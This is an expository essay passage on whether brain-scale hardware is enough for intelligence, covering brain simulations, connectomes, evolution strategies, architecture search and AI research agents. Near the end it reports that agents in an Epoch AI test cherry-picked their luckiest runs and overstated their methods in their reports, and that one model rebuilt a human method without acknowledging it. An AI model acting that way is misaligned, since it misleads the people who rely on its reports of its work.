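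*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) used rules closer to biology. Each neuron has a set of active genes that depends on its position, and the strength of a connection depends on how the two neurons' genes interact. Training adjusts the genes' locations and interactions, not the connection strengths directly. A digit-recognition network described by about 160 adjustable numbers, a 4,000-fold compression, scored above 80%. But a description that combined random patterns did about as well with as many adjustable numbers. Much of the compression may therefore be possible because recognising digits is easy, rather than because the biological rules are especially good.

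### Networks that grow

In these experiments the genome produces all the weights in a single step. Other researchers have built networks that grow, as Hiesinger recommends. In *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues (2024) studied neural developmental programs, in which every cell follows the same small set of rules. Growth starts with one cell for each input and output. At each of 15 steps, a cell can change its type, produce a new cell or adjust a connection, using only information from its surroundings. The resulting network has up to 100 neurons and controls a simulated body. An evolutionary search then improves the rules.

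At first the method failed completely because the cells quickly became identical and all behaved the same way. The researchers fixed this by giving each starting cell a distinct identity that its descendants inherit. The grown networks then learned to control a robot arm, balance a double pendulum and make two simulated animals run.

They did no better than networks whose rules set all the weights in one step, and on the two running tasks a direct search over the weights reached high speeds much sooner. Nisioti and colleagues expect growth to be an advantage on harder tasks. The results so far are consistent with Hiesinger's view that growth takes a lot of resources, but they don't yet show what benefit it brings. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) adds learning from experience to such growth programs, which is closer to what real brains do.

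Another approach works backwards from a real brain. In a framework called CONGA, researchers trained a growth program to reproduce the paths of nerve fibres in the mouse brain, then compared the program's internal signals with gene activity at the same locations. The program beat a simple linear model, but only when the researchers kept it small. Naidoo reports in *Decoding the Brain's Genetic Wiring Map* that researchers at Nagoya University have also matched gradients in gene activity to wiring across a whole brain. Scientists had previously shown such a match only in simpler systems, such as the eye and nose.

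Compact rules therefore seem able to account for at least the large-scale layout of a mammal's brain. Reproducing that layout is far from producing a working mind, since the fine wiring could still depend on learning. An adult insect's wiring may provide more of what a working mind needs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from an untrained simulation that copies a fruit fly's connections.

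### Brain size across species

If evolution had already found a good brain design before humans appeared, enlarging it might have been enough to produce human intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found evidence for this by counting neurons in many species. In rodents, larger brains tend to have larger neurons, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than brain size. In primates, it rises almost in proportion to brain size. A human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. She estimates that a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

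The timing of human evolution also favours scaling. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, which is about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems evolved. Zador has doubts about scaling up artificial networks, but he thinks human intelligence may be only a small step from a mouse's. The basic plan of the mammalian cortex existed about 100 million years ago, and he knows of no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle.

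But counting cells can't show that their wiring or learning rules stayed the same. A small genetic change could lengthen childhood or alter how synapses change without affecting the count. Humans also have language, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones worked out. Some of the difference between people and other apes therefore comes from accumulated culture, which is hard to separate from the effect of a larger brain.

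Elephants show that a brain's size is not enough if its design is different. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's and has about three times as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group counted 257 billion in one elephant's brain, nearly 98% of them in the cerebellum. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. Elephants also have decades of experience to learn from and a learning system that evolution has tested. Their brains exceed human scale in total neurons, but not necessarily in operations per second, because most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny and receive only a few inputs.

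*What Makes the Human Brain Special* suggests that the number of neurons in the cortex may matter more than the size of the brain relative to the body. That would explain the elephant, but maybe not the long-finned pilot whale, which by one estimate has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. That is roughly twice the human number. The whale figure may be too high, because different research groups used different counting methods. If it is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't determine intelligence either.

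Whales may also be more intelligent than they seem. They have no hands and live where nobody can light a fire or keep written records, so they could not easily develop technology even with a very capable brain. Most intelligence tests also suit animals that can handle objects. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from wiring rather than bodies and culture.

There is also a risk of choosing a measure because it puts humans first. Elephants would rank above humans by total neurons, and whales might by cortical neurons, so an outside observer could not have used either count to predict which large-brained animal would develop mathematics. Similarly, an artificial network's size alone doesn't show whether it could become much more capable by growing, as a small primate brain could, or whether its design would need to change first.

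## Simulations of brain-sized networks and copied connectomes

Reading (a) is the claim that brain-scale hardware is enough even if a network's weights are random. Elephant and whale brains can't be used to test it because evolution tuned them, but computer simulations come much closer to a test. Several teams have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, taking the wiring from anatomical statistics or brain scans rather than from learning.

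### Four large simulations

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished the earliest of these in October 2005, and his short account, *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, survives as a repost. In 2009, IBM simulated a smaller network on a much faster machine, which the project's leader, Modha (2009), described in a long Q&A. Two groups in China later used scans of living people. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) presented a model called Digital Brain in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, which a journal published in 2024. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) described a model with twice as many synapses in *CerebroSim*.

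| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Times slower than a real brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10¹⁵ | Anatomy of mammalian cortex | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 × 10¹² | Statistics from cat cortex | 100 to 1,000 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 4.8 × 10¹³ | Scans of one of the researchers | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ | Brain scans | not stated |

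CerebroSim is the closest to reading (a). Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used scans of nerve fibres to set the probability that a neuron in one block would connect to a neuron in another. That gives at most 400 million probabilities for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses. Within each block the wiring followed a general pattern, and the remaining details were random. The program drew every weight at random and never changed it. It doesn't have to store the synapses, because it can regenerate them from a random seed whenever a neuron fires.

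The machine sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 24 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. This was about 1% of its theoretical peak, because most of the work in such simulations is moving small pieces of data around. The only behaviour Feng and colleagues report is patterns of spikes. In a sample of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, a "normal" version fired steadily, while a version meant to imitate epilepsy fired in irregular clusters.

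The two earlier runs produced similar results. Izhikevich saw alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings of real brains, and groups of neurons that switched between active and quiet states. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors.

IBM's team presented the company's logo to its network, and activity spread in a wave, much as it does in experiments on animals. The synapses could change with experience, but Modha warned that the network was not learning the logo. He added that the rat-scale and cat-scale simulations did not behave like rats and cats, because neuroscience could not yet provide "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system". Popular Science (2013) reported that IBM ran a much larger version in late 2012, with 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain, and that it ran 1,500 times slower than real time.

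### Fitting a model to a brain scan

Digital Brain is a partial exception, because Lu and colleagues tuned its synapses. They adjusted a model of 200 million neurons until its simulated functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) signal, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, followed the signal from the man in the scanner. They then drew the synaptic strengths for all 86 billion neurons from the same distributions as in the smaller model. Neurons of the same type in the same block shared settings, because the team had no way to fit trillions of strengths individually.

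With the man at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure kept adjusting the model to follow the same signal the researchers then compared it with.

The visual task is a harder test, though the model never received any pictures. The man looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. The researchers inferred from his scan what activity had entered his main visual area, injected it into the same area of the model and let it spread. The correlation between model and scan was above 0.98 in that area but averaged 0.53 over the whole brain. A formula fitted to the man's real brain activity and ratings then converted the model's activity into predicted ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with his own. So some information travelled along roughly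 the right routes in the model, but the man's brain had already processed the pictures, and the formula depended on his ratings.

In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on this work, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the model has about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing speed of the largest supercomputers. They conclude that existing machines are roughly big enough to model every synapse. If so, hardware is no longer the main obstacle to running a simple network the size of the brain.

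### Markram's objection

Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, called IBM's announcement "a hoax and a PR stunt", according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). He objected that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches and no detailed ion channels, the molecules that produce a neuron's electrical signals. On this view, IBM's network left out nearly everything that makes a brain work, so IBM had not tested an untuned brain.

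Some of the anger was about a claim Modha had not quite made. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists, telling them that the project was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. His team's prize was for high-performance computing.

The objection also applies to Markram's own work. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung credits Markram with realistic neurons but notes that Blue Brain connected them largely at random, forming a synapse with some fixed probability wherever two fibres touched. He also criticises both projects for lacking a clear criterion for success, since anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain.

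Larger simulations with detailed neurons now exist. The Allen Institute describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers built it to show how damage from diseases such as epilepsy spreads, so it isn't a test of whether extra detail would make a network more capable.

### Nobody trained these networks

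One could reply that these projects were meant for neuroscience, and that nobody gave the networks a body, a goal or training, so it is not surprising that they showed no intelligent behavior.

This is correct, so the simulations provide very little evidence about reading (b), hardware plus a simple learning rule. A newborn brain without senses wouldn't do much either. But the reply can't defend reading (a), because saying that the network needed training means giving up the claim that hardware is enough without it. The results are what one would expect if an untuned network is useless, although nobody looked hard for anything else.

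Training these networks would also have been very difficult. At its fastest, Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time, so simulating 18 years of experience would take almost 1,200 years. Wang and Aimone note that learning in the brain happens over seconds to months, and that researchers would ideally simulate it much faster than real time. Adding learning would also increase the computation needed for each simulated second. Feng and colleagues left learning out because there isn't enough biological evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, adds that large spiking simulations are poorly suited to repeated runs with different settings, which a search over settings would require.

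Spiking neurons are also hard to train with gradient descent. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change to a weight often has no effect on the output, which leaves no slope to follow. Researchers have ways around this problem, which ordinary artificial networks don't have. Large language models are built from these ordinary networks, and they can do far more than CerebroSim even though they resemble a brain much less.

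Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate spiking neurons, could at least reduce the energy needed. Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) describes Darwin Monkey, which has more than two billion artificial neurons and typically uses 2,000 watts. Its 960 chips hold around 100 billion synapses, or roughly 50 per neuron, compared with more than 1,000 per neuron in CerebroSim. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

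Darwin Monkey runs two kinds of software on the same hardware. One is a version of the language model DeepSeek, which reasons and solves mathematical problems. The other is a set of simulated animal brains, from worm to macaque, which the university presents as a tool for neuroscientists. The reasoning comes from the language model, which people trained.

### What a connectome records

Copying a brain would be a way to get good settings without searching for them. The usual starting point is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each with an electron microscope and trace every fibre from one slice to the next.

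The map shows which neurons meet, where, and at how many synapses. It does not directly show how strong each synapse is, although larger synapses tend to be stronger. It also leaves out:

- how each neuron responds to its inputs, which depends on its ion channels;
- signals that travel outside synapses, such as chemicals that drift to more distant neurons;
- the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear.

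Without those rules, a copied brain could not form new memories or learn new skills.

Seung thinks a simulation needs a connectome plus a model of every type of neuron. For a human brain, he expects most of the information to be in the connectome, since there are far fewer types of neuron than neurons. Similarly, a radio contains only a few kinds of part, so its wiring diagram explains most of what it does.

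### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons of about 100 types, so nearly every neuron, along with its twin on the other side of the body, may need its own model. This supports Kokotajlo's suggestion to Shah that a worm might be harder to simulate per neuron than a person.

Researchers published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986. When Seung wrote, around 2012, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. Most of its neurons don't spike, so the standard simple model of a neuron doesn't apply to them, and they are harder to record from than a mouse's. The map also didn't show whether a given synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.

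Later experiments showed that the missing information matters. Francesco Randi and colleagues, in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals did not spread as anatomy-based models predicted, partly because of chemical signalling outside the synapses, which no wiring map shows.

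There has been some progress since. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* lists among the achievements of spiking models a worm circuit for sensing and movement, connected to a simulated body and surroundings. That circuit is only part of the worm's nervous system, which researchers mapped four decades ago. The whole system would have been simulated long ago if copying a brain were mostly a matter of computing power.

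### The fruit fly

The fly has been easier in some ways. In 2024 a collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Two studies in *Nature* that year used fly wiring to predict what neurons do.

Philip Shiu and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model almost entirely from the fly brain's wiring map. All the model's neurons followed the same simple equation. The strength of a connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, and the chemical the neuron was predicted to release determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. They then tested the model's predictions in living flies, and most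 of the predictions held.

The model used the kind of simplified neurons that Markram had dismissed. For feeding, at least, accurate wiring mattered more than realistic neurons. But feeding is close to a reflex. The model also left out the fly's hunger and past experience, and its neurons were inactive until someone stimulated them.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues copied the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, but not the strengths of the connections or the properties of the neurons. They found values for these by using gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in videos. The simulated neurons then behaved much like the real ones measured in 26 earlier studies, even though the training used no recordings of neural activity.

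The network had about 1.5 million connections, but training had to set only 734 numbers, because cells of the same type shared their values across the whole eye. Copying the wiring made the remaining search tiny. The method combined two shortcuts, taking the structure from the map and using gradient descent to find what the map left out.

In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, described in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, but its controller was an ordinary artificial neural network that they had trained. The 2026 study produced behaviour from a copied connectome of the brain and nerve cord without training it.

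A fly's brain has about 600,000 times fewer neurons than CerebroSim, yet the untrained copy does something recognisable because evolution had already found its wiring. This strongly supports the sceptics' claim that settings matter more than size. It also counts against their pessimism about shortcuts, because engineers obtained those settings with a microscope, without repeating evolution's search.

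The result may not extend to people. Zador accepts that humans spend far longer learning than other animals do. Much more of an adult human's ability may therefore lie in synaptic strengths, which a connectome records least well.

### Mapping a mouse or a human

The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue so far covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. An American programme called MICrONS completed it in 2025. A whole mouse brain is around 500 times as large. *Scaling up Connectomics*, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, estimated that mapping one would cost roughly ten billion dollars and take more than a decade. Newer methods may be much cheaper, and several groups are trying to cut the cost by a factor of 100.

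A human brain has about 2,500 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same price per cubic millimetre, mapping it would cost some $25 trillion. Any predicted date for a human map therefore depends on a guess about how fast that price will fall, and so far there is little evidence to base that guess on.

A former manager of MICrONS argues in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that even the fly map depended on three funders happening to support the right pieces of work. The essay proposes a research institute with at least $1 billion, which could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, though that schedule is probably optimistic because the essay is a pitch for money. It also proposes recording whole brains during complex behaviour and making molecular maps of how synapses change, at perhaps $100 million each,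 because connectomes alone won't be enough. Similarly, a review of "digital twin" brains, reported by the University of Warwick, found that a faithful copy depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure as well as on computing power.

More money could change this situation considerably. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

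## Experiments with machine search for weights, wiring and learning methods

Nobody can copy a human brain yet, so engineers who want good settings for a large network have to search for them. The amount of computing a search needs depends heavily on how much information each trial provides. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error for every weight, whereas biological evolution used only the survival and reproduction of whole animals. Evolution strategies, a family of engineering methods dating from the 1960s, use similarly little information, so comparing them with gradient descent is a good way to measure how much the extra information helps.

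### How evolution strategies work

An evolution strategy improves a network by repeating these steps:

1. Make several copies of the network, and add small random changes to all the weights in each copy.
2. Run every copy on the task and give it a score.
3. Multiply each copy's changes by how far its score was above or below the average, take the mean over all the copies, and move the original network in that direction.

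We can show the arithmetic with the fruit-price network. Both weights again start at 1, and the bag of one apple and two pears costs 5. Suppose we make four copies and, for simplicity, raise or lower each weight by exactly 0.1.

| Copy | Apple weight | Pear weight | Error | Better than average by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.89 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 4.41 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.61 | 0.44 |
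| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.29 | −1.24 |

The mean of the weighted changes is

apple: 0.1 × (1.16 − 0.36 − 0.44 + 1.24) ÷ 4 = 0.04

pear: 0.1 × (1.16 + 0.36 + 0.44 + 1.24) ÷ 4 = 0.08.

So the method raises both weights, the pear weight by twice as much, which is exactly the direction gradient descent chose.

Finding this out about two weights took four runs, each of which gives a single number. Copy 2's number, for example, shows that raising the apple weight and lowering the pear weight made things worse overall, but not which change was responsible. Separating the two effects requires comparing copies, and more weights mean more effects to separate. Computing a gradient takes only as much computation as a few runs, even with more weights.

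Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, derived how the problem grows. In their simplest model, the score rises steadily in one direction and is flat in all the others. If there are d weights, N copies and a step size α, each update moves the network

- a distance of α in the useful direction;
- a distance of α√((d − 1)/N) sideways, in random directions.

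With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the network moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as forwards. The search would need about one copy per weight to make the two distances equal. For a network with as many weights as a brain has synapses, that would mean about 10¹⁴ runs per step.

But sideways movement does harm only if it affects the score. If the score depends on only 100 combinations of weights, 30 copies are enough to keep the harmful movement to less than twice the useful movement. The computation needed therefore grows with the number of these combinations, or effective dimensions, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

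### Tuning language models without gradients

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated bodies. The results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a network from rewards, but the search needed more experience and many copies of the network. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of copies at 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. For years afterwards, researchers used the method on networks with at most a few million weights, and many assumed it could not work on networks with billions.

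Qiu and colleagues tried it on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per step. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
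|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning used the same total number of practice questions, but in most cases evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning's performance.

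Evolution strategies did strikingly well on a task where gradients lose much of their advantage, so the result does not mean that blind search is as good as gradient descent. Like evolution strategies, reinforcement learning on this task starts from one score per answer. It uses gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely, but no gradient connects the score itself to the weights. When a model learns to predict text, by contrast, every word gives an error that gradient descent can trace back to each weight.

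Dailey and colleagues tuned a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles. After the early part of training, all 30 copies usually scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

Their explanation is that random changes to billions of weights have almost the same total size every time. They therefore damage each copy by about the same amount, and the differences between the scores still show which directions are better. Averaging then cancels much of the random movement. With their settings, their formulas imply that the final step is about 11 times shorter than the change made to any one copy. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, as it does in their model, it becomes about 120 times smaller, while the movement in the useful direction only halves. When they instead followed the single best copy, with its changes scaled down to a similar size, the model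 improved more slowly.

### Why a trained starting point helps

The theory suggests that 30 copies should be far too few for billions of weights unless only a few dimensions matter. Qiu and colleagues suspected that only a few do, but did not test it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, directly examined the settings around a trained model.

Researchers added random changes to versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and recorded how often a change improved the model's score. The larger the model, the more often this happened. Most of the improved versions did better on one kind of task and worse on others.

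This suggested a much cruder method than an evolution strategy. Gan and Isola tried thousands of random changes to a model with billions of weights, kept the 50 best versions and chose each answer by a vote among their outputs. With the same amount of computation for training, this mostly matched or beat the standard methods. However, answering a question takes 50 times as much computation, and part of the gain came from models learning to format their answers correctly.

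The random search worked because of the training that came first. A smaller experiment used a network that continues a curve after seeing its beginning. Without earlier training, 1,000 random changes to the network hardly altered the shapes it drew, and none made it continue a straight line well. After the network was trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some of the random changes did make it continue the line well.

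The search argument's second premise, that almost all settings do nothing useful, is true of the whole space but can be false near a good starting point. Evolution also had good starting points, because every generation began with animals that had survived long enough to reproduce. But producing a good starting point also takes work, and for these language models that work was a long run of gradient descent on human-made text.

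Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from random weights using an evolution strategy. They increased the number of copies to 1,048,576 per step. To reduce the computation this required, they built each copy's changes from two narrow tables of random numbers, so a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. For models with a billion weights, this made training about 100 times faster than a straightforward evolution strategy, but it did not reduce the number of copies needed.

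The model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained with a basic form of gradient descent. The networks had different designs, so this isn't a clean comparison of the methods. Neither result is impressive, since Gwern associated 3 to 4 bits per character with learning to spell. The more useful finding is that the method trained a network that works entirely in whole numbers, for which gradients are awkward to use.

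Training from scratch took a million copies and tuning took thirty, which is a large gap even if the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Training from scratch doesn't always need so many. Dailey and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network from random weights with only 16 copies, though it had only 60,000 weights and recognising digits is easy. No experiment has produced a capable language model from random weights without gradients.

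### Searching for wiring

Wiring is harder to search with gradients because a connection is either there or not. The usual approach is to propose a design, train its weights by gradient descent, score the result and propose another, so each evaluation requires a full training run.

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google ran a well-known early search for network designs that classify small photographs. For each layer, their program chose the height, width and number of feature detectors from four options each, and it could connect the layer to any earlier one. These choices allow about 10⁵⁸ designs for a 15-layer network. The search used 800 graphics processors at once and tested only 12,800 designs, but its best networks came close to the best that people had designed.

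Zoph and Le had already made the most important choices. Every candidate used convolution, for example, so the program never had to discover it. In 2018 Hanxiao Liu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choices with adjustable mixtures of the options, which let gradient descent select the wiring as well as the weights. This cut the computing time for such searches from thousands of processor-days to a few. A year later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing designs at random from the same options worked almost as well as the search methods, which meant that much of the earlier success had come from the people who chose the options.

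In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha used a computer to search for "weight-agnostic" networks. All the connections in such a network share a single weight, so its ability has to come from the wiring. The search began with networks that had almost no connections. It added units and connections at random, tested each design with several values of the shared weight, and favoured simple designs that worked with all of those values. The number of possible designs had no fixed limit, but Gaier and Ha chose the kinds of change the search could make, the functions a unit could apply and the weights used in the tests.

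The resulting networks could drive a simulated car and make a two-legged robot walk. When all its connections used the same well-chosen weight, one network recognised about 92% of handwritten digits, roughly what the simplest trained classifier achieves. This result comes closest to supporting reading (a), the untuned network, because nobody had trained the weights. But the search had tuned the wiring, so the networks still needed tuning, only in their wiring instead of their weights. The experiment also makes Zador's claim about innate wiring more plausible, at least for simple skills.

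Wiring can even contain a way to learn. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, searched for rules that say which types of cell connect to which. Such rules are far shorter than a list of connections. They give the example of a model with 10 brain areas, 10 cell types and 100 neurons of each type in each area. A list of every possible connection among its 10,000 neurons takes 10⁸ bits. Rules for each pair of cell types in each pair of areas take 20,000 bits, and if all areas reuse the same four wiring plans, about 1,000 bits are enough. (The paper prints higher totals, but these follow from its formulas.)

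Their actual search was much smaller, with two cell types and two kinds of connection. If each permitted connection is either present or absent, 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, wirings are possible. The researchers built 32 small networks per generation, let each learn to classify points in a simple pattern, kept the best wiring and changed it at random. The search eventually found a circuit that calculates slopes by backpropagation. One cell type passes activity forwards through the layers, and the other passes the error back. In a larger network, the same circuit reached 96% accuracy, as good as ordinary backpropagation.

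So the search found backpropagation by trial and error, without being given the algorithm, but it started with parts that suited that answer. One of the cell types could already calculate the difference between a signal and its target, and the adjustable connections already had a learning rule that turns such differences into weight changes. The areas were also arranged in a strict order, with a forward phase followed by a backward phase. The search only had to solve the small remaining problem of how to connect the parts. Granier and colleagues argue that the same approach could find the cortex's unknown learning method if neuroscientists supplied good models of its cells and connections, but those models are a large part of what is missing.

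### Searching for learning methods

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used a system called AutoML-Zero to search for the learning method itself, building programs from basic mathematical operations such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers. The system started with empty programs, made random edits, tested how well each program learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, and copied the better ones. It rediscovered small networks trained by gradient descent, along with some tricks that researchers use to improve them.

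For some tasks in this search, an acceptable program was as rare as one in 10¹². The system could search through that many programs because the programs and pictures were tiny, so a processor could test thousands of programs per second. A search like this would be impossible if each test meant training a large language model. Real and colleagues supplied the list of operations and the test tasks, and they divided each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

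Nearly all random edits to a program break it or do nothing, so most of the tests are wasted. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write the edits instead. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next request for edits. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened their training by 1%. People still chose the problems and wrote the tests. AlphaEvolve changed how the computer carried out the calculation but left the learning method unchanged.

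Anyone can now run a small version of this process. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small model, runs an experiment and keeps the change if the result is better. Fortune (2026) reported that one user, Tobias Lütke, left it running overnight and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments. That is a much higher success rate than one acceptable program in 10¹², but Lütke's agent started with code that already worked.

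### AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

A single user's report is weak evidence of how agents compare with people. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, allows a better comparison because it has a public history of human improvements. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes on the same hardware.

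A related contest with a 124-million-weight model is scored by training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at it by agents running 18 models without internet access. They started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 cut this to 2,726 steps in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 54%.

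No attempt produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models came up with the same good ideas. The stronger models gained more from interpreting their results well than from having unusual ideas. Two identical training runs give slightly different results, so a useful change can look bad by chance. Weaker models dropped an idea after one disappointing run or treated a bug in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed.

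The agents in that contest had a lot of room for improvement, and the successful ingredients resembled methods already in the research literature. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, set a harder test by starting agents from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and its experiments. When METR repeated the measurements, the best final method from Opus 4.8 was about 1.5% faster than the record, and the best from GPT-5.5 was about 1% faster. The apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise.

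METR estimated from interviews with contributors that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. On that basis, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for budgets of up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets of up to about $2,300. Beyond those budgets, the agents' progress slowed, while people's would have continued at about the same rate. The estimate of human effort is rough, and if a 1% improvement by people costs $10,000, those limits rise to about $14,000 and $9,000 respectively. The contest's maintainer would have accepted most of the agents' ideas, but thought the ideas mainly adjusted existing settings and would be less helpful for training other models.

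### The October 2026 test of new ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced that method. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, without internet access, to improve on a strong starting method.

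On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and with equal training time it produced only 15%. Sol appeared to have adapted techniques it had already learned. Fable's method did not improve performance. Both agents also repeated almost identical runs and picked the luckiest results, and their reports overstated how original and effective the methods were.

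Differences between the two contests help explain Fable's very different results. In the speedrun, it could combine familiar techniques and get a fairly clear score after each short experiment. Epoch AI's test required a technique that was new to it, and each attempt took much more computation. Fable was therefore far from a good answer and got less information from the same amount of computation. Evolution strategies perform poorly for the same reasons.

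The models had trouble implementing a known method as well as finding new ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had designed the test, and both already had information about the human method, but neither fully matched its result. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments.

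These results may soon be out of date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that the models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score. Success at optimisation is good evidence that agents can improve known methods, but weaker evidence that they can invent new ones, because an optimisation task comes with a score to improve.

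### Buying shortcuts with computing power

An automated research agent that finds a useful change in a few dozen experiments does far less searching than AutoML-Zero, because it can rule out most edits without testing them. But this ability comes from training on human writing, including decades of machine learning research. It depends on the shortcuts that produced the language model, so it was not available to anyone who had only brain-scale hardware.

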